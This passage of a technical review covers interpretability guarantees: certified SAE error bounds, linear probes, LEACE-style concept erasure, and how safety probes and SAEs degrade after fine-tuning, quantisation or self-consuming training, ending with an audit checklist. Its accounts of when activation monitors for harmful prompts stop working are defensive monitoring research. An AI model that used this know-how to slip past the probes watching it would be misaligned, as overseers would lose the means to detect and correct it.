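Ladner and Althoff built their boxes from reworded Wikipedia sentences. They replaced one word or all the content words before a chosen word with synonyms, or had a language model rephrase the sentence. They then took the smallest box containing the activations at the chosen word, and used gradient search within each box to look for the point that changed the top 20 features most. For single-word replacements, the overlap with the original top 20 fell to 0.27 in the worst layer of GPT-2's SAEs and to 0.62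 for Gemma 2 2B. For rephrased sentences, it fell to 0.05 for GPT-2 and 0.33 for Gemma.

These figures overstate what the experiment shows about paraphrases, because the search can choose any point in the box. In the paper's opening example, the biological features disappear when "someone" becomes "somebody" in a request about culturing a sample, but the listed features belong to a point the search found, not to the reworded sentence. Some feature changes may also accurately reflect the model, since GPT-2's own next-word prediction changed for 21 percent of the single-word rewordings.

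The certified errors do not have this problem, because a guarantee for the whole box covers every recorded rewording in it. For the SAE at layer 1 of GPT-2, the median certified error was below 1. Both the median certified error and the largest errors the search found grew in later layers, so loose bounds alone do not explain the increase.

Retraining the layer-6 SAE with a penalty on the range of possible errors reduced the certified error by about 90 percent, to a median of 50.5. This is still large, since no coordinate in the median box varies by more than 0.69 either way. For a much smaller box of radius 0.01, retraining raised the median certified error from 11.0 to 30.4. The retrained SAE is therefore more predictable over a wide region but less accurate close to the original sentence. Even after retraining, only two or three of the top 20 features were certain to remain, so the guaranteed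 minimum overlap was at most 0.08.

Each guarantee applies to one layer and one box. To cover the whole model, one would have to start from the box of possible inputs and prove that every output of each block falls within the box used for the next block. Ladner and Althoff describe this approach but have not carried it out. At layer 6 of GPT-2, their boxes are about five times too small for it.

### Ignoring small details

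Several of these attempts fail because a proof must assume the worst about every detail the explanation leaves out. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose borrowing from renormalisation, a set of methods in physics for describing a system at a coarser scale while tracking how the discarded details affect it. For example, describing a gas by its temperature and pressure leaves out the positions of its molecules.

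For a neural network, the coarse description might keep only the largest groups of related features. Greenspan and colleagues distinguish the finest structure the network has learned from the finest structure an interpretability tool can resolve. For instance, a larger SAE can split a feature for "scientist" into features for Einstein and Turing. Greenspan and colleagues want tools whose resolution matches the network's, and guarantees, "or at least diagnostics", about when we can ignore the finer details.

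Whether a detail is negligible depends on the quantity being explained. If f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(100x), dropping the second term changes the output by at most 0.01. But the slope of f varies between 0 and 2, while the slope of x alone is always 1. The simplified function therefore predicts the output well but doesn't explain the gradient. A guarantee needs a stated quantity and a bound on how much the discarded part affects it.

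Greenspan and colleagues present a research agenda and do not claim that neural networks meet the conditions that make renormalisation work in physics. If they could prove a bound on the combined effect of fine details, it would address the errors that undermined the shortest proofs of Gross and colleagues. They have not yet derived such a bound for a trained language model.

### Inputs, size and changed weights

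A proof needs an exact description of the inputs it covers. "Four integers between 0 and 63" is exact, but nobody has an equally exact description of all requests for help with a crime. Researchers therefore prove statements about lists of prompts or boxes of activations, and the behaviour they care about may lie outside those sets. For example, Somani verified a circuit on 1,280 prompts and found another input on which it fails.

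Network size also limits which proofs are feasible. Verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so the worst-case time probably grows exponentially. Ladner and Althoff could handle models of up to 2.6 billion weights only by treating each layer separately, and they needed about 1.4 minutes for each sentence at each layer. Gross, Wu and their co-authors proved results about a whole network's accuracy, but only for networks with a single attention layer or a single hidden layer.

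When the weights change, a proof about the old weights no longer applies unless someone bounds the effect of the change. In the network for |x₁ − x₂|, suppose each of the four hidden weights changes by at most 0.01. Each unit's output then changes by at most 0.02, so the network's output is at most 1.04. In a deep network, later layers can amplify a small change, so a bound of this kind can become as useless as the one in the crosscoder example.

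The alternative is to rerun the proof's program on the new weights. Gross and colleagues' mathematical argument holds for any weights in the same architecture, which is why it worked for all 151 seeds. But the new bound may be much weaker if the network has learned a different algorithm. A company that fine-tunes its model every week would also have to rerun the program each time.

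## Probes and concept erasure when training continues

Rerunning a proof after every update can take a lot of computation. Redoing a linear probe or concept erasure takes much less, because each solves a simple problem on a stored set of activations. A probe tests whether a linear function of a layer's activations can detect a concept, and erasure changes the activations so that no linear function can. Both have exact guarantees for the stored activations, but further training changes the activations the network produces.

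### The best linear reader

Suppose we store the activation vectors hᵢ that a frozen network produces for n texts, each with a label yᵢ of 1 (harmful) or −1 (harmless). A logistic probe with weights w and bias b minimises

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖², with λ > 0.

If we move from (w, b) in the direction (v, c), the second derivative of this loss is

Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(v·hᵢ + c)² + λ‖v‖²,

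where pᵢ is the probability, strictly between 0 and 1, that the probe gives to label 1. The second term is positive unless v is zero, in which case the first term is positive unless c is zero too. The loss is therefore strictly convex, and it has exactly one minimum if both labels occur. Without the penalty there may be no minimum, because if a linear boundary separates the two classes perfectly, larger weights always lower the loss.

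The fitted probe doesn't depend on a random seed, and no other linear probe has a lower penalised loss on the stored activations. Both are true however the network learned its features. But neither shows that the network uses the concept, because the probe's direction may have no effect on later layers, just as an SAE feature may have none.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found a similar gap in practice when training small language models with an extra loss that kept chosen content readable by linear probes. New probes read this content very accurately, but replacing the activations that held it barely changed the models' behaviour.

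Probes can also be much better at identifying a model's situation than at predicting its behaviour. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, features from a Llama model identified a prompt's domain with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's future behaviour reached an AUROC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than that of always guessing the more common outcome.

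### Removing a concept from every linear reader

Let X be the activation vector and Z the concept. X linearly guards Z if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor of Z from X has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. *LEACE* (2023), by Belrose and colleagues, proves that X linearly guards Z exactly when all classes have the same mean activation vector. Equivalently, every coordinate of X has zero covariance with Z.

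The proof that equal class means are enough uses the convexity of the loss. Within each class, a linear predictor's average loss is at least the loss at its average prediction, which is its prediction at the class mean. If all classes have the same mean, that prediction is the same for all of them, so a constant predictor that always outputs it does at least as well.

For the converse, suppose there are two classes and the loss is logistic, and start from the best constant prediction, p = P(Z = 1). The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at that point is E[(p − Z)X] = −Cov(X, Z). If this is not zero, a small step against the gradient lowers the loss, so some linear predictor has a lower loss than the best constant prediction.

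An affine map with matrix P changes the covariance Σ_XZ to PΣ_XZ. It therefore achieves linear guardedness exactly when P sends every column of Σ_XZ to zero. Many matrices do this, and LEACE chooses the one with the smallest mean squared change to the activations:

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − E[X]).

Here W whitens the data, removing correlations and giving every direction a variance of 1. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WΣ_XZ, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. For a concept with two classes, the formula removes one direction.

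Suppose two coordinates have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and only the first has a nonzero covariance with the concept. LEACE replaces the first coordinate with its best linear prediction from the second, which turns (x₁, x₂) into (0.5x₂, x₂). The mean squared change is 0.75. Setting the first coordinate to zero would also erase the concept, but with a mean squared change of 1.

If the data are already white, LEACE removes the direction in which the class means differ. For two equally common classes with means (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), Σ_XZ is (0.25, 0), so LEACE sets the first coordinate to 0 and keeps the second. Suppose the second coordinate is normally distributed around 0 in both classes, with variance 0.2 in one and 1.8 in the other. By the theorem, no linear probe has a lower convex loss than the best constant prediction. But a nonlinear rule that checks whether |x₂|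 is below 0.70 classifies 74 percent of the examples correctly.

Guarding one layer doesn't prove that the rest of the network cannot use the concept, because the later layers are nonlinear. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE to every layer in turn, which they call concept scrubbing. They consider only linear readers because of the linear representation hypothesis, which is disputed.

### Keeping the information a task needs

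Erasing gender from the activations of a model that predicts professions can also remove information about professions, because the two are correlated. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) also require erasure to leave the covariance between the activations and the task label unchanged. Their method, SPLICE, finds the map that erases the concept and preserves this covariance with the least change to the activations. Such a map exists if, after whitening, no direction that covaries with the task is a combination of those that covary with the concept.

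If both coordinates in the correlated example have the same nonzero covariance with the task label, SPLICE preserves the first coordinate's covariance with the label by turning (x₁, x₂) into (x₂, x₂). LEACE halves that covariance because it gives (0.5x₂, x₂).

If we refit a linear classifier without a penalty, this difference disappears, because both outputs contain exactly the information in x₂. More generally, Holstege and colleagues prove that any two projections that remove the same directions lead to the same predictions after such a refit, if the loss has a unique minimum. The choice of projection matters when the refit has a penalty or the classifier stays frozen. A frozen classifier that reads only the first coordinate outputs x₂ after SPLICE but 0.5x₂ after LEACE. Refitting the last layer of a language model usually takes too much compute, so the choice often matters for these models.

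### Within a diagnosis and on new data

Class means can be equal over the whole population but differ among people with the same task label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in chest X-rays. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase is whether the patient has a chest tube, a common treatment for a collapsed lung.

Suppose that the mean activation vector depends only on the diagnosis, with m₁ for a collapsed lung and m₀ otherwise. Let π₁ be the share of patients with a tube who have a collapsed lung, and π₀ the share among patients without one. The means for patients with and without a tube then differ by

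(π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀).

This must be zero for the two means to be equal over the whole population. If tubes and collapsed lungs are associated, m₁ must then equal m₀, so a linear reader can no longer make the diagnosis. Erasure therefore cannot guard the concept both overall and within each diagnosis while keeping a linear signal for the task.

For example, let π₁ be 0.8 and π₀ be 0.2. After erasure, one coordinate might have a mean of 1 for patients with a collapsed lung and 0 for the rest, with 0.6 subtracted in either case if there is a tube. Its overall mean is then 0.2 both with and without a tube, so a linear probe trained on everyone finds nothing. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the coordinate is on average 0.6 lower for those with a tube. The diagnosis alone also predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.8, and erasing the tube from the activations cannot change that.

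He, Li and colleagues found mean differences within task classes after LEACE in all four image models they tested on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities. They propose a variant, TC-LEACE, that removes these differences within each class. On the chest X-rays, it recovered most of the linear task performance that LEACE had lost. Leakage within each diagnosis stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's, so the result is evidence for better diagnosis at similar leakage, but not for lower leakage.

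All these guarantees hold exactly only on the data used to fit the eraser. With 200 examples per class and unit variance within each class, the estimated mean difference has a standard error of 0.1 in each coordinate, so the class means of new data can still differ by about 0.1 per coordinate after erasure. A logistic probe fitted to the eraser's own data always returns a constant, so its AUROC of exactly 0.5 confirms the algebra but is not evidence about new data.

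### Nonlinear erasure needs more assumptions

An erased representation is protected against all nonlinear readers only if it is statistically independent of the concept. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder that turns an activation vector into an erased code and a decoder that rebuilds the vector from the code and the concept label. If the code is independent of the concept, no reader can predict the concept from it better than a constant guess would. If the decoder also rebuilds every vector perfectly, the code has lost only information that the concept label supplies.

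The theorem assumes that a deterministic function generates each activation vector from the concept and some remaining information, and that these two inputs are independent. Gender and profession are not independent when some professions employ mostly women. The function must also be injective, so no activation vector can come from two different concept values. The overlapping classes in the whitened example violate this assumption. In a simulation by Simai and colleagues, small violations of independence made the results only slightly worse.

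Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the dependence between code and concept. Both terms are estimated from a finite sample, and the problem is nonconvex. Simai and colleagues state that their theorem describes codes that meet the ideal conditions and doesn't guarantee that training finds one. Their method balanced hiding gender against predicting profession better than earlier nonlinear methods did. But its users have only test results as evidence that the code is independent of the concept, whereas LEACE guarantees equal class means on the data used to fit it.

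### When the activations change

If further training rotates the whitened activations by 30 degrees, the class means move from (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0) to (0.43, 0.25) and (−0.43, −0.25). The old eraser still removes only the first coordinate. The means differ by 0.5 in the second, so a linear reader can detect the concept again. After a 90-degree rotation, the old eraser leaves the entire difference in place, and the class means no longer differ in the first coordinate, which the old probe reads.

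More generally, if training turns each activation vector h into h′ = Ah + c, the old projection P guards the new activations only if PAΣ_XZ is zero. If A is invertible, applying an old probe to A⁻¹(h′ − c) gives the same scores as before. We can estimate this correction by running the same texts through both versions of the model and fitting a linear regression from the new activations to the old ones. The regression needs no labels, and with a ridge penalty it is another convex problem with one solution.

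No theorem guarantees that an affine map fits well after an update. The linear identifiability theorem requires equal outputs, and further training is usually meant to change them. In Dingeto's experiments, the performance of probes for a model that was still training fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps, but an affine map fitted on paired activations restored it in all nine cases. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance. Full recovery also required stretching or shearing the activations along 16 to 64 directions.

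Realigning an old probe fails if the new activations no longer encode the concept linearly. The affine map followed by the old probe is itself a linear probe on the new activations, so it cannot have a lower loss than the best new linear probe on the data used to fit both.

Dingeto observed such a decline in Pythia-160M, which he had first trained with an additional loss term to keep 64 chosen words readable. When he continued training without that term, the average AUROC of newly fitted probes fell from about 0.99 to 0.84 after 250 steps and to 0.80 after 2,000, close to the 0.78 in a model that had never received the extra training. Applying the term at every tenth step preserved much more of the readable content.

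### Safety probes on larger models

If an update moves the activations only slightly, the old probe remains reliable. Its score on a text changes by at most ‖w‖·‖h′ − h‖, where w is the probe's weight vector and h and h′ are the activations before and after the update. If this bound is smaller than the distance between the old score and the threshold, the probe's decision stays the same. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, is designed to keep such changes small, but fine-tuning is not.

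*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) compared the two kinds of update on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan trained probes to detect harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal information and prompts the model should refuse, then applied the frozen probes to 12 updated versions of the models, at six layers and with five probe-training samples each. The table gives the change in AUROC over 2,520 comparisons.

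| Update | Median change | Fell by 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantisation | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights only | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on a 4-bit model | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

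The decline also depended on the concept. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57 percent of comparisons for personal information, but in only 8 percent for refusal. For harmful prompts, the median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but the share of prompts detected at a 1 percent false alarm rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points. A small drop in AUROC can therefore accompany a serious drop in detection at the threshold in use.

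New probes recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost AUROC in 42 comparisons, which suggests that most of the information was still there in linear form. In a separate test, realignment without labels repaired all 111 probes that needed it. Duan used a lenient standard, counting a probe as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or reached 0.70. But with the best alignment, probes for personal information reached 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Random maps and maps fitted on mismatched texts did not work.

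These losses are much smaller than the near-total failures in Dingeto's experiments. Duan updated the models by training only low-rank adapters, which may explain part of the difference. He tested only two models, and his results don't establish how probes would behave after the much longer training between two releases of a commercial model.

### SAEs on updated models

An SAE has the same problem, made harder because its features switch on and off at thresholds. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and applied SAEs trained on the original model. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models at the end of training, for the raw activations and for the codes of an SAE with 262,144 features.

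| Fine-tuning task | Layer 7, raw | Layer 7, SAE | Layer 22, raw | Layer 22, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference between sentences | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

A high cosine similarity between raw activations can be misleading if they share a large common component. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. But if one feature is active when the second coordinate is positive and another when it is negative, the two vectors activate different features, and the cosine between their codes is 0. The low similarity of the codes therefore shows that the old SAE encodes the fine-tuned model's activations differently, but not how much of the difference affects the model's behaviour. Comparing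 fine-tuning with random changes of the same size would show how much of the difference comes from the SAE's sensitivity.

Compression is again less disruptive. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half of the weights in the main matrices of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. SAEs trained on the original models worked only slightly worse on the pruned models than SAEs trained on the pruned models themselves.

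Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, followed SAEs through five generations of training. In each generation, a language model trained only on text written by the previous generation, while a control model received the same amount of training on real text. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts the next word poorly. By the fifth generation, perplexity on real text was 2.13 times that of the control for Pythia-160M and 1.46 times for Gemma-2-2B.

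The original SAE reconstructed the activations of the self-trained models less and less accurately. Fine-tuning the SAE on each new generation closed most of the gap to the control. The experimenters also tested the features themselves with sparse probing, which uses only one, two or five SAE features to detect a concept. On Pythia, sparse probing remained worse than in the control even after the SAE was fine-tuned, but a probe on all the features did about as well as in the control, so the information was still in the code but spread over more features.

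Gupte, Cai and colleagues use a linear autoencoder to explain how this can happen. Rotating its features within the space they span does not change the reconstruction. Suppose one feature marks French, another marks formality, and all four combinations are equally common. After a 45-degree rotation, the features are (French + formal)/√2 and (French − formal)/√2. Adding the two and dividing by √2 recovers French exactly, but a threshold on either feature alone classifies French correctly for at most three of the four combinations. The sparsity rule of a real SAE discourages many such rotations, so the argument shows only that good reconstruction does not guarantee useful individual features.

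The results for Gemma were less consistent. Reconstruction worsened most in the late layer. Fine-tuning the SAE repaired nearly all of the damage and largely restored sparse probing performance, but tests that removed selected features gave mixed results. Each series of models came from a single training run. SAE features also depend on the SAE's seed, so fine-tuning the old SAE makes it easier to track features across updates than training a new one.

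### What to measure after each update

The following checks come from the assumptions that an update can break:

1. Apply the old probe to the new model's activations on labelled texts, and measure the detection rate at the threshold in use. With 100 harmful texts, an estimated rate of 90 percent has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so finding a modest decline takes a larger set.
2. Fit a new probe and test it on other texts. If it works where the old one fails, realign or replace the old one. If both fail, the concept may no longer be readable in linear form at that layer.
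3. Apply the old eraser to new activations from texts that played no part in fitting it. Compare the class means overall and, if the claim covers them, within each task class. If they differ by more than sampling error, refit the eraser. A claim about nonlinear readers also requires a test with nonlinear readers.
4. Measure an SAE's reconstruction error and its sparse probing accuracy separately, and check whether the descriptions of its features still predict when they are active.
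5. Repeat any intervention that supported a claim about what the network uses. If an update changes only the layers after the probe, the probe gives exactly the same results as before, but the network may have started or stopped using the concept.

Duan recommends checking every probe after fine-tuning and spot-checking after quantisation. He also trained a model to predict which probes would fail, using only information available before testing the updated model. On a kind of update that was not in its training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes in AUROC, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average. The predictions can help an auditor decide which probes to test first, but they cannot replace the tests. Realignment requires the old model's activations on the same texts, so the auditor has to store them before the developer deletes the old version.
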